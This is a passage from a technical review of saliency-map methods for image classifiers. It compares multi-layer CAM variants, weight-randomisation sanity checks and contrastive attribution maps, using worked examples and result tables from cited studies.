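Grabska-Barwińska tested whether this works because of the biases. The test removes pixels in the order the map ranks them, from least to most important, until the network changes its answer. With a good map, more of the photo can be removed before that happens. To correct for the effect of removing pixels regardless of which ones they are, the test repeats the procedure with a map made for a different photo.

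In VGG-16, maps made from a layer's activations outperformed maps made from its biases at every layer. Summing the activation maps of the top three layers was enough to outperform FullGrad, although this version of FullGrad pooled the biases by layer, while the original pools them by channel. Adding more layers helped further, but adding the pixels made the result worse. In ResNet-50, averaging the top two layers worked best, and including more made the maps slightly worse. FullGrad's advantage over a single map therefore probably comes from using many layers, and the right number depends on the network.

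### How many cells does the object cover?

The size of the object also affects which layers are worth using. An object that covers a share $\rho$ of the image covers about

$$n = \rho\,H\,W$$

cells of a layer whose grid measures $H$ by $W$. On a 7 by 7 grid, an object that takes up a tenth of the photo covers about five cells, and one that takes up 2% covers only one. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, recommend adding a finer layer when the object covers fewer than about four cells of the deepest one.

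SVD-Fusion CAM arranges a layer's gradients in a matrix with one row per position and one column per channel. Grad-CAM replaces each column with its average, while HiResCAM keeps the whole matrix. SVD-Fusion CAM uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple patterns ordered by strength, and keeps the strongest one to three, so every position still has its own weight. It multiplies these weights by the activations, sums over the channels and discards negative values. It then enlarges the maps from two layers and adds them.

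Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested this on PASCAL VOC, where objects cover 44% of the photo on average, and on brain scans with tumours that cover about 3%. They measured how often the highest point of the map fell on the target:

| Images | Deepest layer only | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 91.2% | 94.7% |
| Brain scans, all tumours | 25.8% | 43.3% |
| Brain scans, pituitary tumours | 7.3% | 27.7% |

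On average, a pituitary tumour covers 0.9 cells of the deepest layer and 12.7 cells of the finer one. On PASCAL VOC, the second layer added 21.4 percentage points for objects smaller than 5% of the photo and 1.0 point for objects larger than 35%.

The gain depends on keeping a weight for each position. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues combined the same layers with a single weight per channel, accuracy on the brain scans fell from 20.5% to 18.7%. This agrees with the drop that Rebuffi and colleagues found when they combined Grad-CAM maps on VGG16.

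The threshold of four cells has a looser justification. After enlargement, a map's highest point lies at the centre of a cell, so it can miss a small object that falls between two centres. An object one cell wide always contains a centre, so this alone justifies a minimum of only one cell in each direction. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ask for two, partly because each cell of the deepest layer combines a 2 by 2 block from the layer before. They describe their argument as geometric, not as a theorem.

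Their measurements give some support to the number. On PASCAL VOC, adding a second layer increased the share of the map inside the object's box for small objects and reduced it for large ones. The effect switched from an increase to a reduction at between 3.3 and 4.5 cells. But the deepest grids in the two datasets were similar in size, 7 by 7 and 8 by 8, so a rule based on the object's share of the photo would fit almost as well. Testing a network with a much finer last grid could distinguish the two rules.

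A map can also be poor when the tumour covers enough cells. Two other types of tumour, gliomas and meningiomas, cover similar numbers of cells, about 2.5 and 3.0. SVD-Fusion CAM put 1.7 times as much of its attribution on gliomas as an evenly coloured map would, and 4.2 times as much on meningiomas. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the network may recognise gliomas partly by changes in the surrounding tissue, outside the tumour's outline. If so, marking those changes may be correct.

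### Is any layer better than another?

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that the differences between layers are not differences in quality. They split the network at a chosen layer and apply integrated gradients to the upper part. The path runs from the activations that a black image $x'$ produces to those that the photo $x$ produces. At any layer, the scores $M_{ij}$ should then add up to the difference between the two outputs, so Cui and Fan judge a map by its attribution error:

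$$E = \Big|\sum_{i,j} M_{ij} - \big(S_c(x) - S_c(x')\big)\Big|.$$

If the error is small, they consider the map a valid explanation. They reject localisation tests because these assume that the network uses the same evidence as people. A poor-looking map from an early layer shows only that the network has not finished processing the photo at that point.

They compared this method with LayerCAM at the five stages of a VGG network, on 5,000 ImageNet photos:

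| Stage | LayerCAM | LayerCAM with negative gradients kept | Cui and Fan's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 287.7 | 9.28 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 164.1 | 8.11 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 91.1 | 7.32 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 45.2 | 5.97 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 17.1 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The errors for their own method are small at every stage, but this does not show that the layers are equally good, because the error depends only on the map's total. Suppose the dog logit is 10 points higher for the photo than for the black image, and a correct map puts 9 points on the dog and 1 on the lawn. A map that puts 1 point on the dog and 9 on the lawn also has an error of zero, and so does one that puts all 10 in a corner. Integrated gradients add up to the correct total at any layer if the software takes enough steps, so the attribution error cannot show that a layer's map puts the points in the wrong place.

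Even by this measure, layers can differ. Cui and Fan also tested DETR, an object detector in which a transformer encoder further processes the output of a ResNet. When they explained the class probability, the error was 0.03 at the encoder's output and 0.27 at the ResNet's, which is large for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. They attribute the difference to the layers in between, which make the path from the ResNet's output to the class less linear and therefore require more integration steps. This explanation does not fit the fifth stage of VGG, where the error is larger than at the three stages before it, and Cui and Fan leave the reason open.

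Grabska-Barwińska tested more directly whether correct totals make a map better. Removing the biases from ResNet-50 made the scores add up exactly at every layer. The signed maps became more accurate, but the best maps obtainable from the network did not improve. Grabska-Barwińska concluded that completeness "is not essential for interpretability".

Cui and Fan are right that a map which misses the object can still be an accurate account of the layers above it. Their DETR pictures show that resolution is not the only reason late maps look better. The ResNet's output and the encoder's output can have the same grid, yet the encoder's maps matched the objects more closely. But Cui and Fan recommend deep layers for showing the features the whole model bases its decision on, so in practice they do not treat all layers alike.

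### Different tests favour different layers

In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) searched for the best layer for several methods on VGG16 and ResNet18. They chose the layers using 50 ImageNet photos with object outlines and then tested them on 566 others, which guards against overrating a layer that did well by luck. For LayerCAM, they selected one layer for localisation and another for pixel flipping, a deletion test that replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the image's average colour and records how fast the logit falls.

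| Network and layer | Attribution inside the outline | Highest point inside the outline | Pixel flipping (higher is better) | Change after small changes to the photo (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, layer 2 | 58.0% | 85.5% | 2.19 | 5.51 |
| VGG16, layer 14 | 57.6% | 79.8% | 2.47 | 2.66 |
| VGG16, random map | 42.5% | 45.8% | 1.59 | – |
| ResNet18, stage 2 | 54.9% | 86.5% | 1.43 | 0.91 |
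| ResNet18, stage 4 | 66.4% | 97.1% | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| ResNet18, random map | 42.5% | 44.0% | 1.07 | – |

In VGG16, the earlier layer scores better on localisation, though only narrowly on the share inside the outline, and the later layer scores better on pixel flipping. In ResNet18, both results are reversed, so nobody could have predicted the best layer for one network from the results for the other. The layer numbers for VGG16 include ReLUs and pooling steps.

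The most surprising result is at the fourth stage of ResNet18, where LayerCAM's highest point is on the object in 97.1% of the photos, yet removing the pixels it ranks highest lowers the logit more slowly than removing random ones. A likely reason, based on Grabska-Barwińska's criticism of deletion tests, is that scattered holes create fine patterns that disrupt a network wherever they are, while deleting pixels by a coarse map removes one compact patch and leaves the rest of the photo clean. Pixel flipping may therefore favour early layers simply because their maps are finer.

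The bias may not be the same for all images. On brain scans, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that the finer, two-layer version of their map did worse in a deletion test than the single-layer version. The areas under the deletion curve were 0.510 for two layers and 0.453 for one, where lower is better. They suggest that removing scattered pixels damages a scan less than removing a solid region.

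Even maps from neighbouring layers can differ a great deal. Zimmermann and Loho's method, SplitCAM, rewrites a network as the difference between two networks without negative weights and uses one of them to draw a map similar to LayerCAM's. In VGG16, the map's highest point was on the object in 91.2% of photos at layer 12 and 83.6% at layer 14, the next convolutional layer. The pixel flipping score rose from 1.79 to 2.40 between the same two layers.

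## Does the map depend on what the network has learned?

The randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues measure weight dependence, which is how much a map changes when the network loses what it has learned. The tests require only a copy of the network whose weights the researcher can change, without object outlines or severed connections.

### Replacing the weights

The main test randomises the network from the top down:

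1. Draw a map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers and draw the map again for the same photo and class.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves all the others as trained.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps. They also used a small convolutional network and a network of dense layers, both trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

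They measured similarity in four ways. Two were Spearman's rank correlation, with the signs of the scores and with absolute values. Another compared the directions of the edges in the two maps. The fourth was SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares small patches of two images. For patches $a$ and $b$ with means $m_a$ and $m_b$, variances $v_a$ and $v_b$, and covariance $v_{ab}$, it is

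$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{c_1 + 2\,m_a m_b}{c_1 + m_a^2 + m_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_2 + 2\,v_{ab}}{c_2 + v_a + v_b},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. Identical patches score 1. As a check, they compared gradient maps of 50 photos with random noise, and all four measures were close to 0.

The gradient map changed when the weights did. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed no change in any network, however many layers were random. In a separate example, guided backpropagation was applied to an Inception v4 network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays. It gave virtually the same picture with trained weights as with random ones, as one would expect of a method that mostly redraws its input.

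Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. In their maps for a photo of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after several randomization steps, and the maps' absolute values stayed highly correlated with those of the original maps. But when signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM passed, although its SSIM on Inception v3 was as high as that of guided backpropagation. The SSIM may be high because an enlarged Grad-CAM map is so smooth that it hardly varies within the 5 by 5 pixel patches they used. Both variances and the covariance are then small compared with $c_2$, so the second factor in the SSIM formula is close to 1 whatever the two maps show.

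### Training on shuffled labels

A network with random weights is an unusual object to explain, so Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. They trained each network until its predictions matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

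The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke into separate pieces. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In the gradient times input and integrated gradients maps, many signs changed but the digit's shape remained. An analyst who saw only one of these maps could easily take it for a sensible explanation.

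Part of the map's shape comes from the architecture. For example, a network might apply one 3 by 3 filter to a greyscale image, pass the result through a ReLU and add up the outputs. The gradient at a pixel is then the sum of the filter weights that connect it to units that are on. In an even area, the nine surrounding units are usually all on or all off, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. At an edge, some units are on and others are off, so the gradient changes there. The map therefore traces edges even if the filter is random.

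### Reading the curve layer by layer

Plotting the similarity after each step shows which weights the map depends on. A sharp fall at the first step means the map depends on the classifier, the part that turns features into class scores. If the similarity stays high at first and falls later, the map depends on lower layers but hardly on the classifier.

*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of plant disease detection, contains an example of each. The table gives the mean rank correlation with the original map for 40 images of apple plants. Each row adds to the layers already randomised:

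| Layers randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Block 18 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Blocks 14 to 17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Blocks 10 to 13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Blocks 6 to 9 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Blocks 0 to 5 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Grad-CAM changes a great deal at the first step, while SmoothGrad changes little until blocks 14 to 17 are random. The SmoothGrad map seems to show features that the upper blocks learned, largely regardless of how the classifier uses them. This reading fits the curve better than the conclusion in *FedXCrop* that low-level image structure determines much of the map. When the correlation falls to 0.32, blocks 0 to 13 still have their trained weights, so edges and textures alone cannot have kept it high before then.

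Sixt and colleagues also ran the test on methods with modified backward rules. Only DeepLIFT passed, which agrees with their convergence results. Randomising the last layer sometimes turned a map into its own negative, which looks like a large change, so they compared the original map with both the new map and its negative and kept the higher similarity.

Randomising one layer at a time can isolate that layer's effect on the map. Top-down randomisation can't, because every layer above it is already random. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applied both tests to maps that explain how similar two photos are to a network. Randomising any one of three layers alone lowered the correlation to about 0.1, but randomising a fourth left it at 0.92, so the map hardly depended on what that layer had learned.

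### Signs and black pixels

The first objection concerned integrated gradients. An early workshop paper on the test had reported that integrated gradients maps barely changed on MNIST. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, attributed this result to two choices in the analysis.

One was including the black pixels. Integrated gradients with a black baseline always give a black pixel a score of zero, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. These shared zeros raise the rank correlation whatever the network does. Suppose an image has ten pixels, eight of them black, and the other two have absolute scores of $(5, 1)$ before randomisation and $(1, 5)$ after it. The rank correlation over all ten pixels is 0.98, even though the order of the two non-black pixels has reversed.

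The other choice was to take absolute values. Suppose two pixels have brightness values 10 and 1. One network has gradients $(0.5, -0.8)$ at these pixels, and the other has $(-0.3, 0.6)$. Multiplying brightness by gradient gives scores of $(5, -0.8)$ and $(-3, 0.6)$. The ranking by signed score reverses between the networks, but the brighter pixel has the larger absolute score in both.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 MNIST images. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to 0. When they used absolute values and excluded the black pixels, it fell sharply at the first step and then levelled off at about 0.4. They found almost the same correlation, 0.42, when they multiplied the image by each of two random vectors and compared the results. The remaining similarity therefore comes from the image, not from weights that the two networks share.

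Later results support them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues reported correlations calculated with and without the signs of the attribution values, and the signed correlations fell as soon as randomization began. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that the correlation for integrated gradients on an Inception network was close to zero once the last layer was randomized.

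The objection holds for the scores but not for the heatmap, which is what most people look at. A heatmap of absolute values still shows the bird after randomisation. Sundararajan and Taly agree that visualisation needs more care. They recommend separate colours for positive and negative scores, and they point out that rescaling the colours hides how the sum of the scores approaches zero as randomisation removes what the network has learned.

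Comparing a map with the input is a direct way to find out how much of the map comes from the input. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather forecasts by a graph neural network, does this with integrated gradients. It correlates the trained network's map with a random network's map, and each map with the input. If both maps resemble the input, we can learn little about the weights from their resemblance to each other. The study uses five random networks and, for each target, shows the random network's map that is most similar to the trained network's, so that one unusually different map cannot make the method look sensitive to the weights.

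### When the task hides the difference

On MNIST, the digit is the only thing in the image. A random network's map may highlight it because nothing else is there, while a trained network's map should highlight it because it contains the answer. The two maps can therefore agree even if the method is sound. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that ImageNet has a similar problem, since its photos often show one centred object.

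They describe the task as a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses for the maps. To remove its influence, they propose testing the same method on several tasks, including artificial ones in which the trained network should ignore part of the image.

One network learned to detect whether the bottom half of an MNIST digit had been deleted. For an intact digit, guided backpropagation gave a clearly different map with the trained weights than with random ones. In a second task, each image contained a digit and either a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, and each network's map marked the object that network had learned to name.

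They also joined pairs of small ImageNet photos, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from one group of five classes, which included espresso, so a ResNet18 had to learn to ignore the photo from the other group. It reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient marked only the espresso with the trained network, but they marked both photos when the weights were random.

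These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. Training can change which units are active, and this changes the map through the ReLU mask. But Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye, and their tasks do not show that the method separates two classes for a single network. On the ordinary images where the trained and random maps agree, a user still cannot tell from the map whether the network has learned anything. Their more lasting point is that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, because both the gradient and guided backpropagation pass on well-designed tasks.

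### What survives when the top layers are random

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from conflicting results on two tests. Guided backpropagation does worse than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients when the top layers are randomised. But guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed all three in a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet photos, which replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photo with blurred copies.

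They say this is partly because top-down randomisation leaves the lower layers trained. The network is then $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ is the randomised upper part. If $\phi$ does not respond to a patch of lawn, no choice of $g$ can make the output respond to it. An accurate map must leave the lawn blank both before and after randomisation, so the two maps must be somewhat similar. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, the LRP maps still marked the outline of a fish and left grass and the surface of a lake mostly blank.

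Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose a random unit receives inputs from a strong group $L$ and a weak group $S$, and every input in $L$ is at least $K$ times as large as any in $S$. If the weights are normally distributed with mean zero, the probability that $L$ contributes a positive sum and $S$ contributes an even larger one is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|L|}{|S|}}\right).$$

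For groups of equal size and $K = 10$, this is about 3%. So a region that strongly activated the trained lower layers will usually dominate the random network's output too.

In a ResNet, skip connections also carry some of the signal past each block's weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the network's logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones. Because the network had changed little, an accurate map should also have changed little.

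These arguments explain why maps stay moderately similar after the first few steps of randomization. They become weaker as randomization reaches the lower layers, because a fully random network has no trained lower layers. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same even when the whole network was random.

The deletion results are also a weak defence. Zheng and colleagues attribute both findings to the alignment of these maps with the photo. A map that follows the main object will highlight pixels whose removal damages the prediction, even if it contains little information about the class. Binder and colleagues accept that deletion tests are imperfect and do not dispute that a map should depend on the weights. They recommend using the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check, not to rank the methods that pass.

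### Why a map of noise passes

The other part of their explanation is noise. A method that returned new random numbers each time would pass perfectly. In the SSIM formula, the covariance $v_{ab}$ of its maps is about zero, and the second factor shrinks to

$$\frac{c_2}{c_2 + v_a + v_b}.$$

Binder and colleagues prove that, for maps with fixed patch means and non-negative covariance, expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Gradients in deep networks vary almost like noise from pixel to pixel, so both SSIM and rank correlation give them an advantage over smoother methods that has nothing to do with accuracy.

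Failing the test therefore counts against a map, provided that the network really changed and the comparison kept the signs, but passing it does not show that the map is right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found low similarity after randomising its own model and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". However, the low similarity shows only that the weights affect the map, and they could affect it in the wrong way.

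Researchers can also test whether a map changes when it should not. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes how Kindermans and colleagues shift the inputs and adjust the network so that its behaviour stays the same. Any change in the map is then a fault, so a map of noise would fail.

### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revisions that can both avoid the top-down order, either by starting with the lowest layer or by using only a fully random network.

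Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) reduces noise in the maps before comparing them. It adds slight noise to the photo 50 times, averages the resulting 50 maps for the trained network and for the randomised network, and compares the two averages. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, this strongly raised the similarity for the gradient and SmoothGrad but hardly changed it for guided backpropagation or LRP with the $z^+$-rule. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise in the maps therefore accounts for some of the gradient's apparent advantage, but most of the gap between the best and worst methods remains.

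The revision requires extra computation and evaluates an average map that the user may never see. Hedström and colleagues also acknowledge that noise may be a real property of a method, in which case a test should not remove it.

Efficient MPRT does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into $B$ bins, calculates the share $p_i$ in each bin, and measures the complexity of the map by its entropy:

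$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i, \qquad q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

Here $e$ is the trained network's map and $\hat e$ is the map from a fully random network. For example, if 90% of the trained network's scores fall in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If the random network's scores divide evenly between the two bins, the entropy is 0.69, and $q$ is about 1.1. A higher $q$ is supposed to be better, because a random network's predictions are less certain and its map should be less orderly.

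This changed the rankings considerably. Guided backpropagation, which had ranked below the gradient and SmoothGrad, now ranked above them. Random maps ranked lower than in the original test, as they should, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked lower still. No method was best on every network and dataset.

The new ranking may mislead because entropy ignores where the scores are. If a map's high scores all moved from the dog to the lawn but its set of values stayed the same, $q$ would be 0. Guided backpropagation may also score well for a reason unrelated to accuracy. Nie and colleagues showed that its map copies more of the photo in a random network than in a trained one. A fuller copy has more varied scores, so $q$ can rise even though both maps are copies of the photo.

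Hedström and colleagues also checked whether each version of the test gave stable results after tiny disturbances and different results after severe ones, and combined these checks into a reliability score from 0 to 1. Across 16 combinations of dataset, network and attribution methods, Efficient MPRT scored highest in nine and Smooth MPRT in seven. The original MPRT never scored highest, but many margins were tiny, and all average scores lay between 0.52 and 0.74. The maps from every attribution method, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree when the weights did. All the methods therefore pass a yes-or-no test that accepts any change, but that is a very low bar.

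### Recent uses

Researchers still use both the old and the revised tests. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses Efficient MPRT on maps for remote sensing images. It also compares maps for two classes, since randomising the weights does not test target specificity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises all layers and, because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues, replaces SSIM with the correlation of edge directions and the rank correlation of absolute values. Noise can lower these two measures too, and using absolute values brings back the problem that Sundararajan and Taly identified.

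The most detailed recent comparison of CAM methods comes from Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, who tested their SVD-Fusion CAM and its rivals on 60 brain scans with five sets of random weights. The table gives the average absolute rank correlation with the original map:

| Method | Classifier only | Down to a middle block | Down to a shallow block |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenCAM | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
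| LayerCAM | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| HiResCAM | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

EigenCAM's score of 1.00 follows from its definition. It decomposes the activations of a convolutional layer that comes before the classifier, so randomising the classifier cannot change the map. LayerCAM uses the classifier's gradients but discards the negative ones. With random weights, roughly half of the channels still have positive gradients at any position. Adding up hundreds of these channels gives a map close to the total activation, regardless of which channels they are. HiResCAM keeps the negative gradients, so channels can cancel each other out, and its map changes much more.

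The EigenCAM and LayerCAM maps depend on features the network learned, but they contain little or no information about how the classifier turns those features into a diagnosis. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues conclude that image structure, not learning, largely determines these maps, but the first column does not establish this, because the convolutional layers still have their trained weights there. Once the middle blocks are random too, both correlations fall to about 0.55. LayerCAM had the best pointing accuracy of the rival methods on the brain scans, so a map can locate the tumour well and still reveal almost nothing about why the network chose its class.

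The differences among the lowest scores mean little. Even unrelated maps have an average absolute correlation above zero, and beyond the first column the results varied more between sets of random weights than between most gradient-based methods. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore use the test only to separate EigenCAM and LayerCAM from the rest, not to rank the others.

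## How can a map be made more specific to its target?

Most attribution maps show the evidence for a class, but much of that evidence often supports other classes too. A contrastive map shows what favours one class over another. The simplest way to make one is to explain the difference between the two classes' logits instead of a single logit.

In the two-pixel network, the gradient is $(2, -1)$ for A and $(2, -3)$ for B, so the gradient of $A - B$ is $(0, 2)$. Pixel 1 gets zero because it raises both logits equally. Pixel 2 gets a positive value because raising it lowers B more than A. Multiplying by the pixel values gives $(0, 2)$ again, and these scores add up to 2, which is A's lead over B.

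### What the softmax already subtracts

Explaining a probability instead of a logit is already a partial contrast. If $S_s$ is the logit of class $s$ and $p_t$ is the probability of the target $t$, the gradient of the probability is

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x} = p_t(1-p_t)\Big[\frac{\partial S_t}{\partial x} - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s \frac{\partial S_s}{\partial x}\Big], \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{S_s}}{\sum_{k\neq t} e^{S_k}}.$$

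The weight $\alpha_s$ is the probability that class $s$ would have if the target were not an option, so the strongest rivals count most. In the two-pixel network, B is the only rival, so its weight is 1 and the gradient of A's probability is $(0, 2)$ times a constant.

With more classes, the contrast is less complete. Take again the terrier whose face and fur add 9 to the logits of both "terrier" and "poodle", while its ears add 1 to "terrier" alone. The poodle's weight is 0.89, because the other 998 classes share the rest. The contributions are then as follows, leaving out the factor $p_t(1-p_t)$:

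| Target | Face and fur | Ears |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "terrier" | 9 | 1 |
| Probability of "terrier" | 1.0 | 1 |
| Logit of "terrier" minus logit of "poodle" | 0 | 1 |

The factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ affects only the brightness of the map. It shrinks to about 0.0001 when the network is 99.99% certain, so these maps need rescaling to be visible.

*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) proposed the expression in square brackets as a general recipe for contrastive maps. The recipe applies directly to any method for which the map of a weighted sum of scores is the same weighted sum of their maps. Gradients, gradient times input and Grad-CAM without its final ReLU meet this condition, but guided backpropagation does not, because it discards negative signals during the backward pass.

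Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments. In one, they changed each pixel by at most 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction a gradient map indicated. On nine ImageNet networks, following the weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy, while following the plain logit gradient raised the logit. This confirms the algebra but shows little else, since following a probability's gradient should raise that probability.

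Their other main experiment is more informative. They trained a VGG-16 to recognise 200 species of birds and selected photos for which the second likeliest species had a probability above 10%. They then blurred everything except the areas that a Grad-CAM map marked as evidence for a species, or everything except the areas marked as evidence against it. The table gives that species' share of the probability of the top two:

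| What stays sharp | Original photo | Logit map | Contrastive map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the likeliest species | 71.2% | 74.7% | 85.8% |
| Evidence for the second species | 28.8% | 46.1% | 75.9% |
| Evidence against the likeliest species | 71.2% | 42.8% | 27.1% |
| Evidence against the second species | 28.8% | 40.2% | 19.9% |

With the contrastive map, keeping the evidence for the second species made that species clearly the most likely prediction. With the logit map, keeping the evidence against the second species raised that species' share, when it should have lowered it. Eriksson and colleagues blurred the same number of pixels for both kinds of map, and the pattern was similar when they used gradient times activation or replaced the blur with zeros.

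The contrastive maps for the top two species were almost identical but with opposite signs. We would expect this when two classes hold most of the probability, because each is then the main alternative to the other. Subtracting the average of all other classes instead barely changed the map, because averaging gives each alternative a tiny weight.

### Subtracting one map from another

Contrastive excitation backpropagation subtracts the map of an imaginary "not A" unit from the map of A and keeps only the positive values. The earlier random walk between left and right units shows why this helps. After ten layers, the maps for the two starting units look identical, but subtracting one from the other leaves 0.1 percentage points on the left and −0.1 on the right. After rescaling, the left side is fully bright. The subtraction recovers a trace of the target that was hidden by the pattern shared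 by both maps. But this trace halves with every layer, so in a deep network the method may be amplifying a very small difference and any noise in it.

Rebuffi and colleagues found that contrast raised the accuracy of excitation backpropagation on ResNet50 from 71.5% to 82.2% in the Pointing Game on difficult photos.

Gu and colleagues applied the same idea to LRP with the $z^+$-rule. If $R$ is the map for the target and $R_{\text{dual}}$ the map for its opposite, contrastive relevance propagation computes

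$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}}).$$

Both maps start from the same score, and LRP preserves the total, so the maps are on the same scale. Otherwise, one would have to normalise them first, and a single noisy pixel could determine the scale.

Contrastive LRP builds the opposite of the target in two ways. One version spreads the target's score evenly over all other classes, and the other reverses the signs of the target's weights in the last layer. When applied to VGG16 with a photo of a zebra and an elephant, ordinary LRP gave the same map for both animals, while both contrastive versions marked only the target animal.

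Neither version finds the deciding pixel in the two-pixel network. With reversed signs, A's relevance of 3 goes to pixel 1 and the relevance of "not A" goes to pixel 2, which gives $(3, 0)$. With B as the opposite, both maps are $(3, 0)$, so their difference is zero everywhere. The $z^+$-rule discards the negative weights before the subtraction.

Subtracting earlier solves this. If we merge A and B into a single unit with weights $(0, 2)$ before applying the $z^+$-rule, all the relevance goes to pixel 2. We can do the same in a real network because the logits are weighted sums of the same units. For methods that change the backward pass, subtracting the scores can therefore give a different map than subtracting the finished maps.

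Gu and colleagues also covered a patch of 9 by 9 pixels at each map's highest point and measured how far the score of the correct class fell, on average over 50,000 ImageNet photos:

| Map used to place the patch | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, all other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
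| Contrastive LRP, reversed signs | 0.203 | 0.391 |

On VGG16, contrast improved LRP by about 5% at most, and guided backpropagation did best even though its maps barely depend on the class. The test follows only one class per photo, so it doesn't measure whether a map distinguishes that class from another. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that their maps remain similar for similar classes, which are the classes users most need the maps to distinguish.

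### Removing the part that rivals share

CASE, the method by Williamson and colleagues, removes shared evidence from the gradient before drawing the map:

1. On held-out photos, count the network's mistakes and find the three classes that it most often confuses with the target $u$.
2. Compute the gradient $\gamma_u$ of the target's score with respect to the activations of a late layer.
3. Do the same for the three confused classes and average their gradients to get $\bar\gamma$.
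4. Remove the part of $\gamma_u$ that points along $\bar\gamma$.
5. Multiply the rest by the activations, add up the channels, drop negative values and enlarge the map.

The fourth step is an orthogonal projection:

$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2 + \epsilon}\;\bar\gamma,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

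In the two-pixel network, B is the only possible rival. The inner product of the two gradients is $2\cdot 2 + (-1)(-3) = 7$, and the squared norm of B's gradient is 13. Projecting out B's gradient therefore gives

$$(2, -1) - \tfrac{7}{13}\,(2, -3) \approx (0.92,\ 0.62).$$

Pixel 1 now has the larger value, although it does nothing to separate the classes. This isn't a mistake in the formula, because projection and subtraction answer different questions. The table shows what happens to the logits if we move the two pixels by a tenth of each result:

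| Movement of the pixels | Change in A | Change in B | Change in A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction: (0, 0.2) | −0.2 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Projection: (0.092, 0.062) | +0.12 | 0 | +0.12 |

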